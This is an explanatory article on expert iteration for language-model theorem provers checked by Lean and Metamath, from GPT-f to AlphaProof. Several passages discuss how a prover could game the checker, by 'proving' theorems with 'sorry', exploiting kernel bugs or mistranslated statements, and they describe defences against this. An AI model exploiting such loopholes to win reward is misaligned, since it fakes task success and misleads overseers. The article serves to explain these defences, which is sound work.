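# Expert iteration with formal proof checkers in automated theorem proving

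## What is expert iteration, and what does a proof checker certify?

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find mathematical proofs. Since about 2020, many researchers have built these programs around language models that write proofs in a formal language. This notation is strict enough for another program, called a proof checker, to check every step. Expert iteration is a way to train such a model. The model tries to prove a large set of statements, the proof checker rejects every attempt that fails, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model then tries again. Nobody has to write or grade the proofs, so the amount of training data depends mostly on computing power and the supply of statements.

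### One small theorem

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Isabelle, Metamath or Coq (now Rocq), in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Lean's shared library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, a project Hales led, took about 20 work-years. In machine learning, a prover is a model, with any search procedure around it, that tries to write formal proofs by itself.

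Take a theorem that nobody would dispute: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Here it is in Lean, adapted from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of the standard textbook:

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The statement comes before the `:=`, and after it comes a proof term, a single expression that encodes the whole argument. Here `h` is an assumed proof of "p and q". `And.right h` extracts a proof of q from it, `And.left h` extracts a proof of p, and `And.intro` combines them into a proof of "q and p".

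In Lean, a proposition is a type, just as "integer" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type. For example, if `h` is a proof of "p and q", then a proof of "q and p" can be built from `And.right h` followed by `And.left h`. If the two were swapped, the expression would prove "p and q" instead, and Lean would reject it.

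Proof terms for real theorems get long, so people usually write tactics instead. A tactic is a command that advances a proof by changing the current hypotheses and goals. Lean's *Tactics*, another chapter of the textbook, proves the same theorem with them. In a version adapted from that chapter, the statement stays as it was, and these lines replace the proof term after the `:=`:

```lean
by
  intro hpq
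  cases hpq with
  | intro hp hq =>
    constructor
    exact hq
    exact hp
```

The command `intro hpq` moves the "if" part into the hypotheses as `hpq`, which leaves "q and p" as the goal. `cases` breaks `hpq` into two hypotheses, `hp` (a proof of p) and `hq` (a proof of q). `constructor` splits the goal into two, q and then p, and the two `exact` commands prove them. Running these commands builds a proof term.

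The tactics form a program that builds a proof term, and a language model can choose the tactics. Neither needs to be trustworthy, because the kernel, the small core program of the proof assistant, checks whether the finished term proves the statement. Even if a tactic has a bug or the model chooses badly, a correct kernel rejects any term that is not a valid proof of that statement.

### Soundness, axioms and "sorry"

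A checker is sound if it accepts only proofs of statements that follow from the axioms. A Lean user can declare any axiom, including one that asserts the false proposition, and the textbook shows that a proof of 1 = 0 then takes one line. The kernel is still sound in that case, because 1 = 0 follows from the added axiom. Soundness only concerns accepted proofs, so when the kernel rejects an attempt, the statement may still be true and have a proof that the author missed.

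Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, which Lean's reference manual sets out:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one. It implies the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false.
- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, the types that mathematicians make by grouping related elements together. It makes related elements equal in the new type. Lean uses quotients to build the integers and the real numbers, as the notes of Lean Forward, an academic project, explain.

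Lean also has an axiom behind the word `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and it accepts a file containing `sorry` with a warning. This lets a person sketch a long argument and fill in the gaps later. A training loop has to check for `sorry`, because otherwise a model could "prove" every theorem with that one word.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to detect proofs that depend on `sorry`. Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through the lemmas it cites. Any axiom on the list beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation. The check marks beside a theorem in Lean's editor are weaker evidence, because they appear even when an earlier lemma depends on `sorry`. Kernels can also have bugs, and The Lean Language Reference records one, fixed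 in 2026, that let a malicious program prove a false statement.

### The training loop

With a checker in place, the loop is simple to describe. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran it in Lean in roughly these steps:

1. Collect a set of formal statements. They need no proofs.
2. Have model k make one or more attempts at each statement.
3. Run the checker and keep the successful attempts.
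4. Train on the accepted proofs by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters to make those proofs as probable as possible. The result is model k+1.
5. Go back to step 2 with model k+1.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, wrote the training step as a formula. They tested it on computer code and on mathematics in ordinary language, but it applies just as well to formal proofs:

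$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_k}(y \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here x is a statement from the set D, and y is an attempt at it by the old model, whose parameters are θ_k. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the log probability that the new model would write the same attempt. Multiplying by r removes the failed attempts, so the training is ordinary supervised training on the successful ones.

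A model can improve by training on its own proofs because the proof checker filters out the incorrect ones. If the model has a 1% chance of proving a statement on a single try, it has about a 63% chance of finding at least one proof in 100 independent tries. Training on that proof raises the odds of proving the same statement again and may raise them for others that need a similar idea, so some statements that were out of reach in the first round become provable in the second. Singh and colleagues derive the procedure from expectation-maximization, an older statistical method. In the idealized version, a round of training never reduces a certain lower bound on the model's log-probability of success. That guarantee covers only the training statements, and it may not hold in real runs, which have limited samples and imperfect optimization.

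The old model in the formula stays fixed while it produces attempts, so expert iteration can generate a huge batch before training starts. With a large model, this is easier to organize than standard reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more or less likely according to a reward and keeps drawing fresh samples from the model as it changes.

The formula also gives more weight to easy statements. Each statement's weight in the average is proportional to the old model's success rate on it, so one that the model proves 90% of the time counts ninety times as much as one that it proves 1% of the time, and one that it never proves has no weight. Polu and colleagues removed duplicate proof steps across all rounds, which limits this effect, and found that doing so was important for keeping the loop stable. They also started every round from the same base model and trained it on the accumulated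 proofs. Singh and colleagues also restarted from the base model, and saw much better transfer to other tasks than when they kept training the latest model.

### From board games to proofs

The name "expert iteration" comes from work on games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a program trained to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The program combined an "apprentice", a neural network that picked moves quickly, with an "expert", a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. The apprentice learned to imitate the expert's choices, and its output then guided the expert's search. The search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without it, whereas doubling the number of simulations in the plain search won only 56%. Polu and colleagues credit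 the method to David Silver and colleagues, whose 2017 work at DeepMind applied the same idea to board games through self-play.

In theorem proving, the "expert" is the model's own sampling or search combined with the proof checker, and the apprentice learns from the attempts the checker accepts. But two features of games do not carry over to theorem proving.

A player on the 9-by-9 board that Anthony and colleagues used never has more than 81 moves to choose from, but a prover has infinitely many, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a problem from the 1988 Putnam competition for undergraduates, which is to prove that for all integers a and b of at least 2 there are positive integers x, y and z with ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. The key line of the Lean proof is `use a - 1, b - 1, 1`, after which routine tactics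 complete the proof. The prover can't select that line from a fixed list of moves, so it has to generate it. GPT-f, OpenAI's 2020 prover, did this by using a language model to write tactics as text.

Theorem proving also lacks an opponent. A program that plays against itself always faces a player of its own strength, so the difficulty rises as the program improves. A prover has a fixed list of statements, and if they are all too hard, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. The rules of logic don't automatically break a hard statement into easier ones for practice. Polu and colleagues tried adding statements of varied difficulty so that the model could progress from easier statements to harder ones. A prover's curriculum is the set of statements it trains on, together with the order or frequency in which it sees them.

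### How researchers measure a prover

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a prover solves when allowed k attempts at each. A higher k gives a higher score, so a score without its k means little. Even the same k can involve very different amounts of computation. For some provers, an attempt is one complete proof written from top to bottom, while in the experiments of Polu and colleagues, an attempt was a search that could try 512 × 8 = 4,096 tactics.

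Two collections of problems come up often. The first, *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), contains 488 problems formalized by hand, half for validation and half for testing. They come from the American contests AMC and AIME, the International Mathematical Olympiad, the existing MATH collection, and school and undergraduate courses. Most are algebra, number theory or inequalities. When the original is a "find all" problem, the formal version generally includes the answer, and the prover only has to prove that it is correct.

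PutnamBench is harder. At its release in 2024, it had 640 Putnam problems, all written in Lean 4 and Isabelle and 412 of them also in Coq. It stores each answer separately from the problem statement, so testers can make the prover find the answer too. GPT-4 solved one of the 640 Lean problems that year. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in the enlarged Lean set, at an average cost of about $74 per problem.

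### What acceptance is worth

Researchers use formal languages because most mathematics that language models write is ordinary prose, and the usual ways to grade it let errors through. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, note that these methods either compare final answers with known ones or have a system that nobody can fully trust compare the reasoning with a reference proof. When Singh and colleagues gave a model the correct answer as a hint, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. An answer check passes those solutions, and the next model trains on them.

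Model graders can also rate work too highly. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined machine translations of problems into Lean that an automated judge had rated about 97% correct, but human reviewers put the figure at about 66%. A training loop magnifies such mistakes because it rewards whatever gets past the grader. De Moura writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut."

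Human experts are better judges, but there are not enough of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues needed about ten minutes per formalization for a second person to check the statement alone. At that pace, a million checks would take one person 19 years of working around the clock. A kernel can check proofs at that scale, and confident writing does not affect its verdict. The verdict is crude, though, because a proof with one small gap gets the same score of zero as nonsense.

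The verdict also covers only the formal statement. Lean cannot check whether that statement is the intended one, as The Lean Language Reference warns, so a prover is rewarded even for proving a mistranslated problem. This is a practical problem, since Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches between the formal and ordinary-language versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F.

Acceptance also doesn't mean that the theorem was worth proving. The kernel accepts "if p, then if q, then p" as readily as a deep result. It also accepts "if p and not p, then q", which is vacuous because its hypotheses contradict each other, so any conclusion follows. Both theorems are valid, but a model trained only on thousands like them would learn almost nothing.

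The result also depends on the software around the kernel. Lean tactics can run arbitrary code on the machine that checks them, and a separate script has to read the result and pass it to the training program. The Lean Language Reference places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the submission in an isolated environment, confirms that its statement matches a trusted copy, and allows only approved axioms. Users must still trust, for instance, that the isolation holds and that the independent kernels the tool can run do not all share a bug.

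The kernel checks one proof at a time, so accepting many proofs doesn't guarantee that the next round of training will help. Singh and colleagues saw their gains shrink after a couple of rounds and suspected that the model was overfitting to a small set of problems. More rounds on the same statements might not have fixed that. Polu and colleagues suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating enough statements of suitably varied difficulty, which they had done partly by hand.

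## Does training on checked proofs beat searching for longer?

A prover samples its tactics at random, so a model that fails on a theorem may prove it on the next try. A simpler alternative to expert iteration is therefore to skip the training and let the same model search for longer. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Meta built provers that used both methods, and their experiments give some idea of how much each one helps.

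### GPT-f: two rounds on Metamath

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, introduced GPT-f, which wrote proofs in Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution. At each step, the prover cites an earlier theorem and chooses what to substitute for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it can cite the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. A has to be 3 + 2 and C has to be 5, but the goal doesn't determine B, so GPT-f has to come up with it. Choosing 4 + 1 works well because Metamath defines 5 as 4 + 1, which leaves only 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 to prove.

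The model learned from about 3 million steps in human proofs of some 38,000 theorems. To prove a new theorem, GPT-f kept a list of open goals and ran a best-first search:

1. Pick the goal that the model reached with the highest overall probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all the steps leading to it.
2. Sample 32 possible steps for that goal.
3. Let the checker throw out the invalid ones, and add the subgoals of the others to the list.
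4. Repeat until the proof is complete or the search has expanded 128 goals.

This ranking has a flaw. Every further step multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so deep goals tend to look worse than shallow ones, and the search spreads sideways instead of following a good line to its end. Polu and Sutskever fixed this by training a value function, a score for how promising a goal is. They ran searches on the training theorems, labelled every goal by whether the search had proved it, and trained the model to predict the label. If f(g) is the predicted probability that goal g gets proved, the value is

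$$V(g) = \prod_{g' \in \text{siblings}(g)} f(g')$$

The siblings are the subgoals that a single step produces. The formula multiplies their probabilities because the step helps only if the prover can prove all of them. Searches guided by the new scores then produced new proofs and labels for another round of training.

Polu and Sutskever ran two such rounds and tested the model on about 1,000 theorems held out of training, with four searches per theorem. Its success rate rose from 42.56% to 47.21%. With the new proofs in its training data but no value function, it reached only 43.15%. So nearly all of this model's gain came from learning which goals to pursue, rather than from imitating its own accepted proofs. Imitation did more for a smaller model with 160 million parameters, which went from 34.79% to 38.34% without a value function and to 40.70% with one.

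Extra searching helped too. These are the trained model's results as the number of searches per theorem doubles:

| Searches per theorem | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42.90% |
| 4 | 47.29% |
| 8 | 51.26% |
| 16 | 54.05% |
| 32 | 56.50% |

Starting new searches with fresh samples helped much more than making each search longer. Going from four searches per theorem to eight added 4 points, almost as much as both rounds of training. With four searches, doubling the limit from 128 expanded goals to 256 raised the result only from 47.21% to 47.29%.

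Training also took much more computation than testing. Each round took about 20,000 hours on V100 graphics processors (GPUs), while testing the model with four searches per theorem took about 1,000. Most of the computation in a round was itself search, since the model had to attempt every training theorem to produce data. Polu (2020), in *GPT-f paper*, a forum discussion of the work, put the training itself at only 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours. More searching was therefore the better use of computation for anyone who only wanted to prove those 1,000 test theorems. But a trained model keeps its advantage on later theorems, while extra search has to be repeated for each one.

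On a final test set, GPT-f proved 56.22% of the theorems with 32 searches each, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. The loop contributed a fairly small part of that result. Pretraining on web pages, code and mathematical text had raised the model's score from 31.58% to 42.56% before the first round. The Metamath community also accepted 23 GPT-f proofs into its library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

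### Eight rounds in Lean

Polu and colleagues ran eight rounds instead of two and switched from Metamath to Lean, where proofs are typically ten times shorter because tactics handle routine work. They pretrained a 774-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and 72 billion tokens of mathematics and code, then trained it on human proofs from mathlib.

The model learned two tasks. In the proof-step task, it reads the theorem's name and the current goals, and writes a tactic. The name is a hint about where the theorem sits in mathlib, and so about which lemmas are available. In the proof-size task, it estimates how many more tactics a goal needs. This replaced GPT-f's yes-or-no prediction. There are 11 possible answers, or buckets. Bucket 0 means that the search found no proof, bucket 1 means a proof of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 cover shorter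 and shorter proofs. The value of a goal is the average bucket, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$v(g) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=0}^{10} b\,p_b(g)$$

Here p_b(g) is the probability that the model assigns to bucket b. (The published formula divides by 11, the number of buckets, but the paper's example, in which certainty about bucket 10 gives a value of 1, requires dividing by 10.) A goal with a probability of 0.5 for each of buckets 0 and 10 gets a value of 0.5. The search expands high-value goals first, so it favors short proofs. This improved on the yes-or-no version by less than one point.

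The researchers first used a model that could only write tactics to search once for a proof of each of about 25,000 mathlib theorems. They used the results to train a model both to write tactics and to judge goals. This raised pass@1 on held-out mathlib theorems from 46.7% to 56.3%, a larger gain than the eight later rounds added. On the validation half of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, the score barely changed (28.4% to 28.5%). Learning to judge mathlib goals evidently didn't help much with competition problems.

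The rounds then followed the loop already described, with one search per training statement. In each round, the researchers restarted from the tactic-writing model and trained it for a single pass on the accumulated proofs mixed with the human ones. Because they removed duplicates, each statement in effect had one proof tree, which grew from round to round. If several searches proved the same goal, the tree kept the smallest proof size.

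Successful searches also visited many goals that they never proved, and these went into bucket 0 as negative examples for the value function. Some of these labels are wrong, because a search can leave a provable goal unproved. Searches that did not prove the theorem contributed no training examples.

After eight rounds, pass@1 on the held-out mathlib theorems had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%. The number of training theorems with a proof rose from 17,390 in the first round to 19,476 in the last, and the average proof shrank from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. By then the model's own output made up over 90% of its training data. Each doubling of the number of rounds brought roughly the same improvement.

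Repeated attempts did at least as well as training on this measure. With eight attempts per theorem, the model from before the eight rounds of training proved 66.3%, more than the final model proved with one. Training still helped when both models had the same number of attempts, but the final model's lead shrank from 4.4 points at eight attempts to 3.8 at 64.

### How the researchers equalized compute

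Polu and colleagues claim that expert iteration "dramatically outperforms proof search only" at the same compute budget. To test this, they compared two loops, one that retrained the model between rounds and one that kept the starting model. In every round, both loops made 16 searches for each held-out mathlib theorem, and a theorem counted as solved once any search in any round had proved it. The loop with retraining came to solve more theorems, and its lead grew.

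That comparison equalizes the searches on held-out theorems but not the total compute, because the retrained loop also had to search the 25,000 training statements and train on the results. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a curve to the sampling loop's results and shifted it to estimate how that loop would have performed if all the extra compute had gone into more searches. The retrained loop still improved faster than the shifted curve.

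The equal-compute claim depends on an extrapolation. Nobody ran the extra searches, and the estimate is good only if the fitted curve still holds far beyond the data. The scoring also favors the retrained loop for a reason that has little to do with the quality of any one model. The loop's total pools the successes of several models, which probably fail on somewhat different theorems, whereas the other total comes from a single model. Polu said in a forum thread (Bailey 2022, *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*) that some hard theorems may be proved only once in the entire process and that a later model is not guaranteed to prove them again, though many attempts with the latest model usually succeed.

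An experiment with artificial inequalities provides more direct evidence. A program generated 5,600 statements by nesting well-known inequalities, such as Cauchy-Schwarz, inside one another, with 800 statements at each nesting depth from 0 to 6. An easy example is 2a(a − 68) ≤ (a − 68)² + a², which is 2xy ≤ x² + y² with x = a − 68 and y = a. The model was given human-written proofs of only 100 separate easy statements. The training loop eventually proved six statements at depth 6, while the loop that only sampled proved none.

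In this direct comparison, training led to proofs of only six of the 800 statements, less than 1%, while sampling alone led to none. Each statement got one search per round, so the zero probably reflects fewer than a dozen tries per statement. It doesn't show that thousands of tries would also have failed.

### From textbook exercises to miniF2F

Mathlib consists mostly of general theorems and contains few exercises, so it is poor practice for competition problems. The researchers therefore formalized 327 exercise statements by hand, without proofs. Most came from two textbooks for students in grades 7 to 12. The model searched for a proof of each statement eight times per round. By the end it had proved 100 of them, and the researchers suspected that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

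Adding exercises and inequalities raised the number of searches per round from 25,000 to about 33,200, which could have produced an improvement by itself. As a check, the researchers ran a mathlib-only loop with two searches per statement, or about 50,000 per round, and they credit the exercises and inequalities with the better results on miniF2F. The results on its test half were:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
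|---|---|---|---|
| Before the eight rounds | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| After eight rounds on mathlib alone | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| After eight rounds on mathlib, inequalities and exercises | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

At 64 attempts, the whole process gained 3 points on the test half, or about seven of its 244 problems. The gain on the validation half was larger, from 41.2% to 47.3%. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), which announced the work, gives the headline result as 41.2% against an earlier 29.3%, both pass@8 on the validation half. The matching figures on the test half are 34.5% and 29.2%.

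The model solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proof of one was a single line, and the other problem was much weaker than the original. Polu and colleagues thought the model's main limitation was that it couldn't chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

For at least one of the 100 exercises counted as solved, the proof does not solve the original problem. That problem involves two functions, f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, with A and B different. A typo in the formal version makes both formulas describe f. Setting x = 0 then gives B = A, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. The theorem is therefore vacuously true, and Lean correctly accepted the proof. OpenAI had published this proof as an example of the model chaining several non-trivial steps. Bailey noticed the typo on the day of the announcement, and Polu agreed that it made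 the problem trivial. OpenAI added a footnote, but the 2023 conference version of the paper still contains the faulty statement.

The full run took about 2,000 A100-days, equivalent to 2,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs running for one day. A single proof search took about 0.1 A100-hours on average, so the same compute would have covered about 480,000 searches, or nearly 2,000 for each of the 244 test problems. The model from before the eight rounds gained 5.2 points when it went from one attempt to eight, and another 2.5 points from eight to 64. If the gain from each eightfold increase kept halving, 2,000 attempts would bring it to about 35%; if the gain stayed at 2.5 points, it would reach about 38%. The trained model scored 36.6%, which falls between these two guesses.

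This is also a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that training and longer search could have been about equally worthwhile for a single set of 244 problems. Training is the better choice if people keep using the model. On this test set, the trained model did slightly better with eight attempts than the earlier model did with 64, so it would avoid most of the search on later problems like these.

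Model size involves a similar trade-off. Polu and colleagues found that larger models had a higher pass@1, but sampling from them took so much more compute that a smaller model with more attempts often did better for the same total compute.

### HyperTree Proof Search

In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), Lample, Lachaux and colleagues changed both the search method and when the model was trained.

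One tactic can create several subgoals, and the new search accounts for the need to close all of them. A proof by induction has a base case and an induction step, and proving only one leaves the theorem unproved. GPT-f's search expands goals one at a time and can jump between unrelated partial proofs, while board-game programs usually follow a single path down the tree. HyperTree Proof Search picks a tactic for the theorem, then one for each resulting subgoal, and continues down every branch until it reaches goals it hasn't tried yet. This gives it a complete outline of a possible proof. It then works on all the untried goals in that outline, so any pass might finish the proof.

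The value of a goal g under a tactic t is the product of the values of the subgoals c that the tactic creates:

$$v(g) = \prod_{c \in \text{children}(g,t)} v(c)$$

A solved goal has value 1 and a dead end has value 0. For any other goal, a trained model called the critic estimates the chance of finding a proof. A tactic's value is the product of its subgoals' values. If a tactic produces one subgoal with value 0.9 and another with value 0.1, its value is 0.09, so a single subgoal that is unlikely to be proved is enough to give the tactic a low value. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the subgoals' chances are independent.

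To choose among tactics, the search averages these products over all its passes so far. Call the average Q(g,t). Leaving aside a correction for passes that run in parallel, the Lean and Metamath versions pick the tactic with the highest

$$Q(g,t) + c\,P(t \mid g)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{t'} N(g,t')}}{1+N(g,t)}$$

P(t | g) is the probability that the language model gives to the tactic, N(g,t) is how many times the search has picked it, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for tactics to which the model gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as the search picks a tactic more often, and the search then relies more on the results so far.

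Training ran continuously rather than in rounds. Some machines searched for proofs while others trained on the results, and the searching machines loaded the newest model every five minutes. Lample and colleagues compared this with updates every hour and every six hours in Equations, a simple environment they built for proving identities and inequalities. More frequent updates gave better results over the same training time. The choice of training data mattered even more. In Equations, the system proved 78.1% of 160 textbook identities when it learned only from the shortest proof of each solved goal, and 40.6% when it learned from every proof it had found.

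They also ran the control that Polu and colleagues had estimated with a shifted curve. A fixed model made as many attempts as the one in training, and its progress stalled:

- On the identities, the fixed model never got above 36%, while the trained system reached 91.3%.
- On Metamath, the fixed model levelled off at 66%. The trained system had passed 74% after seven days and was still improving. A larger run reached 82.6%.

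Training and longer search got the same number of attempts but not quite the same compute, because the smaller Metamath runs used a third of their GPUs for training. Giving those GPUs to the search would probably not have changed much, since it had stopped making progress. This comparison is better evidence for training than the shifted curve is.

These scores come from statements that the system practised on during training, although it never saw their proofs. On Metamath theorems that it had not practised on, training raised pass@8 from 55.8% to 65.6%. Before this training, the model reached only 61.2% with 32 attempts, so training helped more than quadrupling the number of attempts on these theorems.

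The gap was by far the widest on the identities. The starting model for that task was trained only on randomly generated theorems, which are much easier than textbook identities. The Metamath model was first trained on about 35,000 human proofs from the same library as its test theorems. Training on checked proofs seems to help most when the target problems differ from the model's earlier training data. More sampling helps less then, because the model rarely produces the necessary steps.

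On Lean, the team could compare directly with OpenAI's prover, using the same mathlib theorems and the same 327 exercises. The scores are pass@64 on miniF2F-test:

| System | Training compute (A100-days) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues, before online training | 50 | 35.3% |
| Polu and colleagues, after eight rounds | 2,000 | 36.6% |
| Lample and colleagues, one day of online training | 230 | 38.9% |
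| Lample and colleagues, seven days of online training | 1,620 | 40.6% |

One day of online training beat the OpenAI result with about a ninth of the GPU time. The table leaves out CPU time, though each of the 200 proving machines used 48 CPU cores. The next six days added just 1.7 points. After seven days the system had proved 139 of the exercises, compared with OpenAI's 100. In another run, the system practised on the validation half of miniF2F and scored 41.0% on the test half. Meta AI's *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* (November 2022) announced that the company's prover had solved ten IMO problems.

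Lample and colleagues expected the available statements to run out as a source of training data, and thought programs would have to generate new theorems. Other researchers were already getting statements by autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements. In the conference version of their paper, Polu and colleagues describe a prover for Isabelle that improved from 29.9% to 35.2% on miniF2F-test through expert iteration and autoformalization.

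By 2026, a small group could do a run of this kind. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter prover in five rounds of search and retraining on about 25,000 competition problems, using a tree search modelled on the one in DeepMind's AlphaProof. The rounds took 60 A100-days, and the prover scored 79.9% on miniF2F-test at pass@32. That's more than double OpenAI's 2022 score with 3% of the GPU time, but better loops are only part of the reason. The team started from Qwen3, an existing open model, and trained it on large collections of Lean code and proofs before the first round. The prover also relied on a separate 8-billion-parameter model to find useful lemmas.

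Wang and colleagues combined training with longer searches, raising the search budget as the model improved, from 512 simulations per problem in the first round to 8,192 in the last. As in OpenAI's experiment, the proofs got shorter in later rounds, partly because the model fit more work into each tactic. The search therefore involved fewer decisions, but Lean took longer to carry out each tactic.

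## How did AlphaProof scale the loop?

The provers of 2022 were trained on tens of thousands of statements, and Lample and colleagues expected that supply to run out. AlphaProof, a Lean prover from DeepMind, was trained on about 80 million. Its developers used a language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, and combined the resulting statements with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, after it had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and Hubert and colleagues published the method in November 2025.

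### A network that estimates the remaining steps

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, about four times as many as OpenAI's 2022 prover. One part, the encoder, reads the current hypotheses and goals. From its reading, the network produces two outputs:

- The policy proposes tactics, six at a time.
- The value estimates how many more tactics the proof needs, written as a negative number. As in OpenAI's prover, it comes from probabilities over a set of buckets, here 64 instead of 11.

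The value is negative because every tactic earns a reward of −1. The return is the sum of the remaining rewards, so a proof that needs ten more tactics has a return of −10, and a shorter proof has a higher return.

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs. Hubert and colleagues scored such a split by the minimum of the subgoals' returns, which is the return of the subgoal with the longest proof, rather than by the more natural sum. Suppose one tactic leaves subgoals that need 3 and 10 more tactics, and another leaves subgoals that need 6 and 7. Both sums are −13, but the minimum is −10 for the first split and −7 for the second, so the second scores better. The researchers liked this rule because it encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. But it can also give a longer proof a better score. For example, subgoals that need 9 and 9 tactics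 score better than subgoals that need 10 and 1, even though the second pair takes seven fewer tactics in total.

A proof with few tactics can still be hard to read, because one tactic can cover many steps of reasoning. Hubert and colleagues' supplement includes AlphaProof's two-tactic proof of an inequality from the 2020 IMO. The first tactic uses a weighted version of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automated solver for inequalities, with five supporting facts to prove the rest.

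Before AlphaProof began learning from its own proof attempts, its network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going over them roughly 50 times. It then trained on 300,000 examples from mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there. The value output also got its first training from these human proofs, since they show how many steps remained at each point.

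### How the search chooses

The search builds a tree in which each node is a Lean proof state and each branch is a tactic. One pass through the tree, called a simulation, works like this:

1. Start at the theorem and follow the highest-scoring tactic at each state until reaching a state that the search hasn't expanded.
2. Sample six tactics for that state, run them in Lean and discard the invalid ones. If two lead to the same state, keep the one that is cheaper by a measure of length and running time.
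3. Estimate the new state's value with the network, and use it to update the scores along the path.

The score of tactic a in state s is

$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad Q(s,a)=\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}$$

This rule has the same form as the one in HyperTree Proof Search. π(a | s) is the policy's probability for the tactic, and N(s,a) again counts how often the search has picked it. V(s,a) is the search's current estimate of the return, and Q converts it into a number between 0 and 1. With the published setting of γ = 0.99, a tactic that finishes the proof immediately has V = −1 and Q = 1. Q falls to about 0.91 at V = −10 and about 0.61 at V = −50.

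Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, and raising a probability to the power 1/200 removes nearly all the differences between tactics. A probability of 50% becomes 0.997, and a probability of 0.1% becomes 0.966. The policy therefore affects the search mainly by determining which tactics are in the tree, and its ranking of them hardly matters. The factor c(s) starts at about 0.001 and reaches about 0.7 after 3,200 visits to a state, so the search first follows whatever looks best and explores more widely later.

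When a tactic creates several independent subgoals, the search tree gets an AND node, so called because the proof needs every subgoal, with a branch for each one. At these nodes, the search replaces Q with 1 − Q, which steers it toward the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. It also passes the hardest subgoal's value back up the tree, in line with the minimum rule for returns. The search focuses on the hardest subgoal because if that one is impossible, any work on the easier ones is wasted. HyperTree Proof Search instead worked on all the subgoals in every pass.

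The six tactics sampled at a state might not include a good one. AlphaProof deals with this through progressive sampling, which means drawing six more tactics at states that the search keeps visiting. It does so whenever

$$n(s) \le C\,N(s)^{\alpha}$$

where n(s) is the number of times it has already sampled tactics at the state and N(s) is the number of visits. With the published values, C = 0.01 and α = 0.6, the second batch comes after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800. Progressive sampling therefore only makes a difference in long searches.

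AlphaProof also keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt. It doesn't have to commit to a step the way a chess program commits to a move, because it has no opponent and DeepMind's version of the Lean environment can return to any earlier state. The search can drop a line of argument and come back to it thousands of simulations later. It stops at the first complete proof, which the ordinary Lean program then checks again.

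AlphaProof has to run an enormous number of tactics, so the team also made Lean faster and more stable. They compiled commonly used tactics to C, which made some of them six times as fast, and limited the size of numbers so that a single tactic couldn't start an endless calculation.

### Eighty million statements

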